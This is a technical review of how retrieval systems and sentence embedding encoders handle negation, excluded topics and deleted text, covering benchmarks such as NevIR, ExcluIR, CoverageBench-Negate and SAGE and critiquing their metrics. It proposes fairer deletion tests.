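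Newer encoders still retrieve documents that the query excludes. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) searched ExcluIR's full collection of 90,406 documents with two OpenAI models and two Qwen3-Embedding models. Each model ranked the wanted document in the top five for about 94% of queries. But the excluded document was also in the top five for 73 to 74% of queries with the Qwen3 models and 88 to 89% with the OpenAI models. The larger model in each family did slightly worse than the smaller one.

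Kim and colleagues reduced this without retraining. A language model extracts the excluded topic from the query, and the system subtracts part of each document's similarity to that topic:

$$S(d) = s(d, q) - \beta\, s(d, q_{\text{excluded}})$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, the excluded document appeared in the top five for 39 to 54% of queries. The share of queries that found the wanted document fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Subtracting the full similarity removed nearly all the excluded documents but also lost many wanted ones, some of which mention the excluded topic in passing.

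#### Why the training didn't transfer

In experiments by van den Elsen and colleagues, training on NevIR's own examples raised the question-answer MPNet encoder's NevIR score from 11.1% to about 50%, and MonoT5-base's from 34.9% to about 71%. To check whether the models had learned something general about negation, they tested the NevIR-trained models on ExcluIR, and models trained on ExcluIR on NevIR.

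Only the cross-encoder, MonoT5, improved on both datasets regardless of which one it was trained on. ColBERT, Mistral and the bi-encoder improved only on the dataset they were trained on. Truong and colleagues report that an MPNet encoder retrained on other negation data rose from 8.1% to 18.1% on NevIR but fell from 69.3% to 46.8% on ExcluIR.

NevIR and ExcluIR contain different kinds of negation. Petcu and colleagues used a language model to classify examples from both according to their own taxonomy. Of 225 NevIR pairs, 79 used a word such as "not" or "no", 54 used a negative prefix or suffix, and 44 used a word that is negative in itself. In ExcluIR, 82% of the queries were classified as exclusions, and many of the rest turned out to be exclusions phrased differently, such as "while avoiding any mention of".

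NevIR and ExcluIR also require different changes to an embedding. On NevIR, a small difference between queries must match a small difference between documents. On ExcluIR, a phrase such as "apart from" must reduce the influence of the name that follows it. NevIR's training pairs don't teach the second skill. Models seem to have enough capacity for both, because training on the two datasets together gave the best or nearly the best result on each.

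Van den Elsen and colleagues attribute MonoT5's success partly to its size, but Mistral has about 30 times as many parameters and didn't transfer. Their other explanation, that a cross-encoder reads the query and document together, is more plausible but remains a guess, because the comparison includes only one model of each type.

Training on NevIR also damaged ordinary search, as measured on MS MARCO by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the correct passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, and 0 if it is outside the top ten. The version of the MPNet encoder that did best on NevIR scored only 0.06. It no longer matched names reliably and returned passages about other well-known people. A version chosen to balance the two tests had a NevIR accuracy of 48.9% and an MS MARCO score of 0.20. In a similar training run by Petcu and colleagues, the encoder scored 0.35 after the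 first pass through the data, when its NevIR accuracy was still 12%.

### CoverageBench-Negate

NevIR is small, and its queries were written by crowdworkers who could see the documents. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoverageBench-Negate, a far larger set of document pairs. It is meant to test whether search systems find evidence that contradicts what their underlying language models learned in training.

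CoverageBench-Negate builds on CoverageBench, which lists the separate facts that good search results should cover for each topic. A language model wrote the negation of each fact, found the passage in each document that supported the fact, and rewrote it to support the negation. For example, one document says that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection, and the edited version says that it "often remains elevated". After automatic checks, 63,372 pairs remained, covering 284 topics.

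The researchers then gave each topic's query to three search methods: BM25 and the encoders Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Jina v5 (small). The table shows how often each method scored the original document above the edited one, grouped by how much of the text the edit changed:

| Size of edit | BM25 | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (under 2%) | 83.9% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| Small | 72.1% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
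| Medium | 65.7% | 54.2% | 49.9% |
| Large | 61.3% | 55.2% | 50.9% |
| Vast (over 25%) | 61.4% | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| All | 68.8% | 56.0% | 52.2% |

The figures don't support Abrishamchian and colleagues' conclusion that the two encoders can't reliably tell a document from its negation, or their conclusion that BM25 is far better at it.

#### What counts as a correct preference

Each NevIR query has a right document, whereas a CoverageBench-Negate query names a topic that both documents cover. For example, someone searching for how white blood cell counts change after an infection would want both the document that says they return to normal and the one that says they often stay high. Even a model that interpreted both documents perfectly could score close to 50%, because the query gives no basis for ranking the original higher.

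The benchmark's scoring is consistent with this. Its other test adds the edited documents to the collection and the negated facts to the list that the results should cover, so the best results include both versions. A consistent preference for originals would be a bias against contradictory evidence, which is the failure the researchers set out to find. By that standard, the encoders do better than BM25, although the researchers didn't check whether the edited claims conflict with what the models had learned.

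Scores on this second test fell for all three methods. Some fall is likely for any method, because the list of facts to cover grew while the number of results stayed at 20. The share of facts covered fell by similar proportions: 21.4% for BM25, 22.9% for Qwen3 and 23.6% for Jina. A measure that also penalizes repetition fell more for the encoders than for BM25.

#### Why BM25 prefers the original

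BM25 has no representation of meaning. It adds up a contribution from each query word $t$ that appears in the document:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f_t\,(k+1)}{f_t + k\,(1 - b + b\,|d|/L)}$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ appears in the document, $|d|$ is the document's length, $L$ is the average document length, $k$ and $b$ are constants, and $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words. The formula treats "not" like any other word, and "not" contributes nothing if it isn't in the query.

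An edit can still lower the score in two ways. It can remove query words, as it would for a search about when the count will "return to normal". It can also lengthen the document, which slightly reduces the contribution of every query word. If an edit only inserts "not", and the query doesn't contain that word, BM25 always scores the edited document a little lower. This could explain why BM25 favours originals most strongly after tiny edits. Larger rewrites can add query words as well as remove them, so their effect is less predictable. The researchers didn't separate these effects, but counting the query words in the released pairs would make that possible.

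NevIR supports this explanation, because it bans the distinctive words that BM25 depends on, and TF-IDF scored only 2.0% there. Another check would be to add a harmless sentence to the originals in CoverageBench-Negate. If BM25 still preferred the shorter, unedited versions just as often, its preference would have nothing to do with negation.

#### What the figures do show

The encoders gave the two documents very similar scores, with a median difference of about 0.01. An edited document will therefore often appear near its original in the results, and a program that reads those results will have to handle the contradiction. This matches what Bian and colleagues found with NevIR's near-copies.

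Even this result has some noise, partly because the three columns cover different pairs. A pair counted for a method only if that method ranked both documents in its top 1,000, which left 28,952 pairs for BM25 and 47,054 for Qwen3. Some edited documents may also still make the original claim elsewhere in the text. In a check of 120 pairs, one reviewer judged that the edited document no longer supported the claim in 88% of cases, and the other in only 58%.

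The same data could test negation properly if the queries were facts instead of topics. One search would use the original fact and the other its negation, and a method would get credit only if it reversed its ranking between the two. The release already includes the negated facts. The test would still need a control for shared words, since the editing model wrote each passage to match the negated fact.

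### Finding contradictions in medical research

In medicine, finding evidence against a claim is often as important as finding evidence for it. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for a competition that required both. They also argue that word matching works better than embeddings for finding contradictions, but their results suggest otherwise.

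They developed the system on 188 claims from SciFact. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for finding supporting and contradicting abstracts:

| System | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, no negation filter | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| BM25 with negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |
| Embeddings with negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |

The filter keeps only sentences that contain one of 23 common clinical negations, such as "no evidence of". An NLI model then decides which of those sentences contradict the claim. BM25 did badly without the filter. With the filter, the embeddings did slightly better than BM25. The filtered systems also retrieved 1,000 candidates instead of 500 when looking for contradictions, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. Those 1,000 candidates are almost a fifth of SciFact's 5,183 abstracts, so the first search needs to do little more than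 find the right topic.

Sahoo and colleagues blame embeddings for another system's low score of 0.023 on contradictions. That system also used 25 versions of each query and a different ranking formula, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the embeddings. They chose BM25 for the competition partly because it needed less computation to search 30 million abstracts. The competition scored systems from 0 to 100, combining the share of returned contradictions that were valid with the share of known contradictions the system found. Their BM25 system scored 8.57, and the best of the 23 entries scored 15.67.

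## Random word deletion on single sentences

*SIFTER* illustrates how much the choice of deleted words matters, using a 16-word sentence that begins "I like this apple because it looks so fresh" and goes on to guess that the apple is delicious. Unsupervised SimCSE, the encoder that learns by pairing each sentence with itself, gave these cosines with the original:

| Deleted words | What is left of the opening | Cosine |
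|---|---|---|
| "like" and "fresh", chosen at random | I this apple because it looks so | 0.792 |
| "because" and "and", chosen as useless | I like this apple it looks so fresh | 0.983 |

Both versions have lost two words and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.86 with the original, so neither length nor shared wording explains the gap. It may come from lost meaning, since the first version no longer shows whether the speaker likes the apple. It may also come from broken grammar, because phrases like "I this apple" are rare in the text that encoders learn from. Even the "useless" words add some meaning, since without "because" the reader has to infer that the freshness is the reason.

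This result comes from only one sentence, and deleting a different random set of words can give a very different similarity. *ESimCSE* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) reports a similarity of 0.32 after random deletion from nearly the same sentence. Inserting "don't", "but", "not" and "dog" into that sentence gave 0.69, so the deletion changed the embedding more than inserting four words, two of which were negations.

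### Shortened copies as training pairs

Researchers have mostly used deletion to train encoders rather than to test them. Deleting words from a sentence is an easy way to make a positive pair, because it needs no human labelling.

In *CLEAR*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a language model from scratch on two objectives at once: predicting hidden words, as BERT does, and giving similar embeddings to two shortened copies of the same sentence. To make each copy, they replaced a random 70% of the tokens with a deletion marker, then merged neighbouring markers into one so that the model couldn't match the copies simply by finding the same words in the same positions. The 70% rate had worked best in a smaller trial of seven rates from 30% to 90%.

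On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the model averaged 85.7, compared with 83.5 for RoBERTa. Most of the gain came from a small entailment test and a test of grammatical judgement. But GLUE scores come from retraining the whole model for each task, so they don't show what the embeddings contain by themselves. On the seven STS sets, without retraining, the average of the model's token vectors scored 56.7. RoBERTa scored 53.8 after training on the same texts without the deletion objective. Both scores are below the 61.32 that averaged GloVe vectors reached in the Sentence-BERT experiments.

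The SimCSE experiments tested deletion more directly. Gao and colleagues started from BERT each time and changed only how they made the positive pairs. The random noise in their own method comes from dropout, which switches off part of the network's internal values on each pass. The table shows agreement with human ratings on the development part of the STS Benchmark:

| How the pair was made | Score |
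|---|---|
| Same sentence twice, with dropout | 82.5 |
| Same sentence twice, without dropout | 71.1 |
| One word deleted, with dropout | 75.9 |
| One word deleted, without dropout | 74.2 |
| 10% of words deleted | 75.9 |
| 20% of words deleted | 72.2 |
| 30% of words deleted | 68.2 |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |

Without dropout, deleting a word raised the score from 71.1 to 74.2, so deletion is better than no variation. Dropout provides variation without removing any words, and adding deletion to it lowered the score. Each further 10% of words deleted lowered the score by about four points.

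These results seem to conflict with the 70% rate that worked best in *CLEAR*, but Wu, Wang and colleagues chose that rate by how well the model did after retraining on each GLUE task. Gao and colleagues compared the cosines directly.

Lost meaning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation for the lower scores. Gao and colleagues tracked two quantities during training:

$$\text{alignment} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x^+)\|^2 \qquad \text{uniformity} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-2\|f(x) - f(y)\|^2}$$

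Here $f$ gives the embedding, scaled to length 1. In the first formula, $x$ and $x^+$ are sentences that people rated above 4 out of 5 for similarity. In the second, $x$ and $y$ are random sentences. Lower is better for both. Training with one-word deletions improved alignment, bringing paraphrases closer together, but fell short on uniformity, leaving unrelated sentences too close to each other. If false pairs had mainly confused the encoder about meaning, alignment should have gotten worse, at least where the rated pairs depend on the kinds of words that deletion removes.

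Choosing carefully which words to delete seems to avoid the loss. *SIFTER* paired each sentence with a copy that lacked only "useless" words and scored 83.92 on the same test, compared with 82.45 for SimCSE. This gain of 1.5 points is less certain than the earlier loss of 6.6, because *SIFTER* also filtered badly formed sentences out of the training data, and the scores of ten SimCSE training runs that differed only in their random seed spanned more than three points.

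### What a shortened pair teaches about "not"

Suppose a sentence contains one "not", and a program deletes each word with probability $p = 0.2$. If it shortens only one copy, "not" disappears from that copy in one pair out of five. Training then treats a sentence and something close to its negation as two texts with the same meaning. If it shortens both copies independently, they disagree about "not" whenever exactly one of them loses it:

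$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

Randomly deleting words from both copies of a sentence, instead of just one, raises the share of pairs in which only one copy keeps "not" from 20% to 32%. Both copies keep "not" in 64% of pairs, and both lose it in 4%.

At the 70% deletion rate in *CLEAR*, only one of the two copies keeps "not" in 42% of cases, both lose it in 49%, and both keep it in 9%. These pairs teach the model about "not" less directly, because the copies are fragments and the marker shows that something is missing. Wu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that deleting "not" can change the meaning, but they expected some noise to make the model more robust.

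False pairs made by deleting "not" also do more harm to an encoder that has begun to respond to the word than to one that ignores it. Suppose the contrastive loss has a temperature of 0.05 and a batch of 64, and the 63 other texts all have a cosine of 0.2 with the sentence. If the copy without "not" has a cosine of 0.9 with the sentence, the loss is about 0.00005, so training on the pair barely changes the encoder. If the encoder has learned to separate the two and the cosine is 0.3, the loss is about 2.25, and training pushes them back together.

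The STS scores in the table would barely reflect this drawback, because negation is rare in most STS data. Testing encoders trained with different deletion rates on the HEROS edits would be a better check.

### Repeating words and detecting edits

Wu, Gao and colleagues wanted pairs of unequal length because SimCSE's encoder can use length as a clue. The two members of a positive pair in SimCSE always have the same number of words, while other texts in the batch usually differ in length. SimCSE's similarity scores differed from human ratings by an average of 18.18 points for pairs of nearly equal length and 16.34 points for other pairs. The researchers took this as a sign of length bias, although the gap is small and the two groups of pairs may differ in other ways.

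Random deletion would vary sentence length, but Wu, Gao and colleagues object that losing a keyword changes the meaning substantially. They repeat words instead, as in "I like like this apple", which keeps every original word. With repetition, the score on the STS Benchmark's development set rose from 82.45 to 84.09. Repetition can't remove a "not", though it can occasionally produce "not not". *SDA* raises a similar objection to deletion and instead makes small additions, such as a comma or "must".

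Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues (2022), in *DiffCSE*, question the goal itself. Deleting or replacing words often changes what a sentence means, so they argue that a good embedding shouldn't stay the same afterwards. Their method trains the encoder to register edits:

1. The encoder embeds the original sentence and learns from the usual SimCSE loss, with dropout as the only variation.
2. A small language model makes an edited copy by hiding some of the words and filling the gaps with its own guesses.
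3. A second network, the discriminator, receives the edited copy and the embedding of the original. For each token in the copy, it predicts whether the token is original or replaced.
4. The discriminator's errors also adjust the encoder, which pushes the embedding to hold enough detail to expose the edits.

The total loss is the SimCSE loss plus a small multiple of the discriminator's loss. After training, only the encoder remains in use.

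The same scheme works with deletion. In that version, a program removed 15% of the tokens, and the discriminator predicted for each remaining token whether the one before it was missing. Scores on the STS Benchmark's development set were:

| Edits that the discriminator had to find | Score |
|---|---|
| None (SimCSE with the same output layers) | 82.22 |
| 15% of tokens replaced | 84.48 |
| 15% of tokens deleted | 82.59 |
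| 15% extra tokens inserted | 82.20 |

Training the encoder to register deletions barely helped, but it avoided the large drop in performance that Gao and colleagues saw when they trained one to ignore deletions. Replacement may have worked better because a missing word often leaves an obvious grammatical gap, which the discriminator can find without using the embedding. A plausible replacement leaves a fluent sentence, so the discriminator has to compare it with the original. The results for different language models give this some support, since the score fell to 81.40 with a tiny model, whose replacements are presumably easier to spot.

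There are also hints that *DiffCSE* handles negation better than SimCSE. For the query "this is not a problem", SimCSE's closest match was "this is a big problem", while *DiffCSE*'s was a sentence doubting that there could be a problem. But for "i think that is not a bad idea", both returned a sentence that calls the idea not good. These examples come from a retrieval test in which *DiffCSE* ranked the right sentence first 78.87% of the time, compared with 77.84% for SimCSE.

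### The sentence compression test

Sentence compression datasets can be used to check whether an encoder responds to the right words. They pair each sentence with a shorter version that keeps its main content, so the words that remain are presumably the important ones. Yao, Jin and colleagues (2023) used these datasets in *How do Words Contribute to Sentence Semantics?* They replaced one word at a time with a mask, a token that stands for a missing word, and measured how far the sentence's embedding moved. They then divided each distance by the total for the sentence, which gave each word an importance score and made the scores add up to 1.

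If the compression keeps $k$ of the $n$ words, and those $k$ words have a combined score of $V$, the metric is

$$\frac{V/k - 1/n}{1/k - 1/n} = \frac{V - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

Yao and colleagues call this Importance Information Gain. It is 0 if the encoder treats all words as equally important and 1 if it responds only to the words that the compression keeps. For example, if the compression keeps 8 of 20 words and these account for 64% of the movement, the gain is $(0.64 - 0.4)/0.6 = 0.4$, or 40%.

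To check the metric, three experts compared two encoders' importance scores for the same sentence in each of 100 cases and chose the better set. The metric matched the majority's choice in 87.

The test uses 10,000 pairs from a Google compression dataset, 1,500 from the British National Corpus (BNC), and 10,000 from the Gigaword news collection. The Gigaword "compressions" are titles whose words all appear in the article's first sentence. Here are some of the results, in percent:

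| Encoder | Google | BNC | Gigaword | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet, mixed data | 52.6 | 33.3 | 58.2 | 48.0 |
| Yao and colleagues' own encoder | 36.9 | 27.2 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| Sentence-BERT, questions and answers | 33.0 | 28.6 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| DiffCSE | 21.6 | 28.7 | 20.8 | 23.7 |
| Sentence-BERT, paraphrases and NLI | 23.7 | 15.4 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| Sentence-BERT, NLI only | 14.3 | 23.2 | 14.2 | 17.2 |
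| Averaged GloVe vectors | 10.2 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 15.9 |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 13.9 | 14.9 | 10.1 | 13.0 |
| BERT, start-token vector | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Yao and colleagues trained their own encoder on 9.8 million pairs of sentences joined by phrases such as "in other words". The encoder had to predict how the two sentences were related, which they believed depends on the main point of each. *DiffCSE*, which is trained to be sensitive to edits, did clearly better than SimCSE, as one would expect.

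Training data affected these scores in nearly the opposite way to the negation results in HEROS. Encoders trained on question-answer data responded to the main content but hardly to "not", while encoders trained on NLI data responded to "not" but scored poorly on this test. The two findings are compatible because the metric depends only on the combined score of the words that the compression keeps. An encoder could reach 100% without responding to "not" if its whole response went to the other kept words.

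Yao and colleagues also found that the encoder trained on NLI data sometimes reacted too strongly to numbers and dates. They suggest this is because annotators often wrote contradictions by changing a number. Which words are important depends on the use. A summary can usually leave out how many interns a legislature is looking for, but a program that checks for contradictions needs the number.

The method has other limits as a test of deletion. A mask keeps the word's position and signals that something is missing, whereas a deletion closes the gap. When the tokenizer split a word into pieces, Yao and colleagues masked each piece in turn and added up the distances, which probably inflates the scores of long and rare words such as names. Masking one word at a time also misses redundancy, where either of two words could be deleted but not both. *Evaluation Discrepancy Discovery* (2021) shows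 that a sentence can have several good compressions that share few words, so an encoder may lose points when the words it ranks highest match a different one. Results also depend on the dataset. Averaged GloVe vectors easily beat the paraphrase-trained encoder on the BNC but lost badly on the other two sets.

### Direct tests, and the lack of recent ones

Few researchers have measured how encoders respond to word deletion in single sentences, and there seem to be no systematic results for encoders released in 2025 or 2026. The most recent direct test, *CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026), uses older models. It deletes between 10% and 90% of the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) from 3,000 sentences and compares BERT, Sentence-BERT and the NLI-trained SimCSE with its own method, which adds a small network on top of BERT.

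At 90% deletion, the average cosine with the original was 0.73 for *CDAE*, 0.67 for SimCSE, 0.53 for BERT and 0.26 for Sentence-BERT. Heydari and colleagues treat a higher cosine as better, which is doubtful at such rates. If "Two children are playing in the snow" is reduced to little more than "are", "in" and "the", a low cosine is reasonable. They do note that heavy deletion may change the meaning, and say they therefore measure stability rather than sameness of meaning.

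Their other, more informative measure was how often a shortened sentence, used as a query, retrieved its original first among all 3,000 sentences. At 90% deletion, this happened 47% of the time with *CDAE* and 13% with SimCSE, the next best. With half the content words deleted, *CDAE* found the original 88% of the time. But an embedding can do well on this test without preserving negation, because a few topic words are usually enough to tell one sentence from thousands of others.

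*CDAE* also has the same problem with deletion as a training method. Each of its positive pairs is a sentence and a copy in which a program has deleted, masked or replaced 70% of the content words. Standard part-of-speech taggers class "not" as an adverb, so the program can remove "not" unless it makes an exception for the word.

Other recent studies only come close to the question:

- *PTEB* (2025) tests the robustness of embedding models by having language models paraphrase the test texts.
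- *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) studies tokens that distort similarity scores when someone inserts them repeatedly. It leaves out deletion because deletion is the inverse of insertion. That is true for any given pair of texts, but inserting a random token adds something foreign, while deleting one removes something the writer chose to include.
- *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines encoders that match text with images. Cutting a query down to its keywords or nouns changed the search results more than shuffling its words did, so small words and modifiers do matter to these encoders.
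- Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, remove text from whole documents rather than words from sentences.

### How a fair deletion test could work

A fair test would make several deletions from the same sentence, equal in size but different in their effect on the meaning. Take the invented sentence "The inspector said that the old bridge is not safe":

| Deleted word | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
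| that | The inspector said the old bridge is not safe | meaning kept |
| old | The inspector said that the bridge is not safe | detail lost |
| not | The inspector said that the old bridge is safe | meaning reversed |

All three results are grammatical, have nine words, and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.89 with the original. Deletion makes it easy to hold shared wording constant, because removing any one word that occurs only once in the sentence leaves the same overlap.

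The main result would be triplet accuracy, the share of sentences whose embedding changes less when "that" is deleted than when "not" is deleted. With 500 sentences, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The test should report deletions that remove a detail, such as "old", separately, because whether they should matter depends on the task.

A fixed list of small words isn't good enough for deciding which deletions are harmless. *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), which analyses court opinions, found that removing "and" everywhere improved its models' results by 0.0019, while removing "or" made them worse by the same amount. The effects are tiny and don't involve embeddings, but they illustrate that a list treats a word the same way wherever it appears. For experiments on language models, *LLM-Microscope* (2025) instead had GPT-4o delete only the small words and punctuation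 that it judged safe to remove in context.

People, or an NLI model with human spot checks, could then compare each shortened sentence with the original. If each entails the other, the meaning is the same. If only the original entails the shortened sentence, the deletion has lost a detail. If the two contradict each other, the deletion has reversed the meaning.

The sentences also need enough variety that an encoder can't pass just by giving "not" a large fixed weight. Deleting "almost" from "The bridge almost collapsed" changes the meaning drastically without removing a negation. Deleting "or not" from "She asked whether or not the bridge was safe" leaves the meaning the same. If an encoder responds to the role of "not" in the sentence, the embedding should change a lot in the inspector example and very little in the "whether or not" example.

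*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) already applies part of this design to insertion. It inserts either harmless tokens or "not" into the same sentence, keeping the number of inserted tokens and their possible positions the same. But "not" can be inserted before any word, which can produce phrases like "the not bridge" that hardly negate anything. Deleting a "not" from the original sentence avoids this problem.

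A test that removes different numbers of words needs to account for text length. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* shows why, using 20,000 online comments.

In that 2026 study, cutting the comments from 150 words to 10 lowered their average similarity to one another from 0.612 to 0.452 with a BGE encoder, while similarity showed no clear trend with an MPNet encoder. A correction for the average cosine, like the one in HEROS, should therefore use random sentences of the same length as the shortened ones.

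Researchers could label random deletions the same way, then average an encoder's responses separately for each kind of effect on meaning. The same drop in cosine similarity would then count in the encoder's favour if the deleted word was "not" and against it if the word was "that".

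## SAGE: removing text from whole documents

SAGE (Semantic Alignment and Generalization Evaluation) applies deletion to whole documents, such as news articles and bills, instead of single sentences. In this 2025 benchmark, Goel and colleagues compared five commercial embedding models with four older measures that only match words or characters. One part tests "information sensitivity", or how closely a similarity score follows the amount of text removed or added. Jaccard similarity scored 0.905 on this part, while the best embedding models scored 0.794. Most of this gap comes from the scoring formula, so it doesn't show that counting shared words detects lost information better than embeddings do.

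### Cutting a stretch or adding filler

The sensitivity test uses 457,420 documents from six collections: biomedical articles, essays by Paul Graham, news, Amazon reviews, US bills and short arguments. A program changes each document in two ways:

- It removes 15%, 50% or 90% of the tokens.
- It inserts Lorem Ipsum, the mock-Latin filler that designers use, equal to 15%, 50% or 100% of the document's length.

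Each change is made at the beginning, middle or end of the document. SAGE removes one continuous stretch of tokens rather than random words, which can eliminate whole topics but leaves nearly all the remaining sentences intact. Deleting half the words at random would damage every sentence but leave traces of every topic. When 90% of the tokens are removed from the middle, only the first and last 5% of the document remain.

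Goel and colleagues then compare each similarity score with a target. If $p$ is the proportion removed or inserted, the target is

$$1 - \frac{p}{1+p} = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

For insertion, the three targets are 0.870, 0.667 and 0.500. For removal, they are 0.870, 0.667 and 0.526. The final score is 1 minus the average distance from the target, so a measure that always hit the target would score 1. Averaged over the six collections, the results were:

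| Measure | Insertion | Removal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard (shared distinct tokens) | 0.960 | 0.850 | 0.905 |
| ROUGE (shared words and word pairs) | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| Levenshtein ratio (shared characters, in order) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.758 | 0.831 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.767 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 0.714 | 0.866 | 0.789 |
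| Voyage voyage-3-large | 0.711 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 0.703 | 0.746 | 0.725 |
| BM25 | 0.669 | 0.677 | 0.673 |

Jaccard owes its lead to insertion. On removal, Cohere's model did slightly better than Jaccard and about as well as ROUGE.

### The target curve is the Jaccard formula

Suppose a document has 800 tokens, all different, and someone adds 400 tokens of filler, also all different and none of them in the document. The two versions share 800 distinct tokens out of 1,200, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.667. The target for $p = 0.5$ is also 0.667. In general, adding $pn$ new tokens to a document of $n$ gives

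$$\frac{n}{n + pn} = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

When the filler shares no words with the document, Jaccard similarity and the target have the same formula. Jaccard scored 0.96 on insertion rather than 1 because real documents and Lorem Ipsum both repeat words. It scored that high because Goel and colleagues chose a target curve that describes word overlap. They justify the curve by arguing that the first changes to a text should matter more than later ones, but many other curves have that property.

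The ROUGE scores can be predicted just as well from the lengths of the texts alone. ROUGE balances the share of each text's words that also appear in the other. If a program removes a proportion $p$ of a document, everything left also appears in the original, so the formula comes to about $2(1-p)/(2-p)$. Comparing its results for 15%, 50% and 90% with the targets gives a predicted score of 0.869, and the reported scores on the six collections run from 0.864 to 0.869. For insertion, the same method predicts 0.880, and the reported scores run from 0.881 to 0.888.

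These measures therefore track how much text changed rather than how much information changed. Cutting a bill's list of definitions would lower ROUGE by nearly the same amount as cutting an equally long passage that sets the penalties.

### A constant answer beats the embedding models

The curve makes even less sense for removing text. When 90% of a document is gone, the target similarity is still 0.526, and the same formula would give an empty page a similarity of 0.5 to the original.

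It also gives two targets for the same pair of texts. If a copy of a document has an equal length of filler added, going from the original to the copy is a 100% insertion, with a target of 0.5, and going from the copy to the original is a 50% removal, with a target of 0.667. Cosine and Jaccard similarity are the same in both directions, so neither can match both targets.

Because all the targets lie between 0.5 and 0.87, a measure can score well by staying in the middle of that range. The table below gives the scores of four imaginary measures. The SAGE paper does not include this check, which requires only arithmetic.

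| Imaginary measure | Insertion | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 0.667 for every pair | 0.877 | 0.886 |
| Returns 1 for every pair | 0.679 | 0.688 |
| Returns 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 as the change grows | 0.699 | 0.708 |
| Returns the proportion of text left | – | 0.796 |

A measure that returned 0.667 for every pair, regardless of the text, would score about 0.88 on both parts. The five embedding models, each tested on six collections, scored lower than that on all 30 insertion results and 29 of the 30 removal results. The exception is Cohere's model on Amazon reviews, which scored 0.894 on removal. Of the nine real measures, only Jaccard has a higher combined score than the constant measure.

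The third imaginary measure always gets the order right, because its similarity falls each time the change grows, but it scores far below the constant. The fourth measure's similarity falls in a straight line as a program removes more text. According to the paper's main text, that behaviour should get the highest score, but the formula in the appendix gives it 0.796, which is also below the constant.

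One problem is that the test compares raw cosines with fixed targets, without correcting for the average cosine each encoder gives random pairs of texts. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, random pairs of Reddit comments had an average cosine of 0.111 with an MPNet encoder, 0.520 with a BGE encoder and 0.924 with DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity. To hit the target of 0.5, the BGE encoder would have to give a document with added filler and its original a lower cosine than two random comments get on average.

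### How far the embeddings moved

The scores still give an upper limit on each model's average cosine, which is the average target plus the average error. The true average equals this limit if none of the model's cosines fell below the targets, and is lower otherwise. For insertion, the limit is about 0.98 for Google's model, 0.97 for Voyage and Cohere, 0.92 for OpenAI's large model and 0.91 for its small one. For removal, it ranges from 0.82 (Cohere) to 0.94 (Google).

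An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024), suggests that the assumption is roughly right. They ran similar experiments on 200 texts from each of five collections and reported some of the actual cosine similarities. After they removed half of a document's sentences from the middle, the median similarity was still 0.95, compared with a target of 0.667 on SAGE's curve.

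It is hard to say whether a cosine of 0.95 is too high. An article usually keeps to one topic, so half of it may contain most of what a search engine needs. A program that checks whether a contract still has all its clauses could not use that number without comparing it with the usual cosine between two complete copies or two different contracts.

Where the change happened mattered a great deal. The next table gives the average cosine after Lee and colleagues inserted filler amounting to 20% of the text. They grouped six of their encoders, two to a group, by how the model represents the position of each token:

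| Position method | Filler at the start | Filler at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (a learned vector for each position) | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| Rotary (token vectors rotated according to position) | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| ALiBi (less attention to distant tokens) | 0.981 | 0.999 |

In every group, the same filler changed the embedding more when added at the start than at the end. Similarly, removing half the sentences from the beginning left a median similarity 10.6% lower than removing them from the end. The ALiBi models look the most robust, but Lee and colleagues did not correct for each encoder's average cosine, so the groups aren't directly comparable.

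Truncation probably exaggerates the difference between start and end. When a text was too long for an encoder, the researchers cut off the end, so filler added after the cut-off point would never have reached the encoder, and the cosine would have been exactly 1.

Lee and colleagues also shuffled each document's sentences and estimated how much each sentence contributed to the document's embedding, by finding the weighted sum of sentence embeddings that came closest to it. Earlier sentences still tended to get larger weights, so writers' habit of putting important things first can't fully explain the bias toward early sentences. But the correlation between position and weight was only −0.13 for the absolute group, −0.12 for the rotary group and −0.08 for ALiBi, which means position explained less than 2% of the variation in the weights. They suspect that the bias comes from training, where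 long texts are cut off at the end and early positions therefore appear more often.

*Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) also reports that the first segment dominates the embedding of a multi-part document, so a search can miss what the later parts contain. For encoders that use the start token's vector as the embedding, it attributes this to the attention patterns, which determine how much each token contributes to that vector. Adjusting the attention when the encoder runs, without retraining, spread the influence more evenly.

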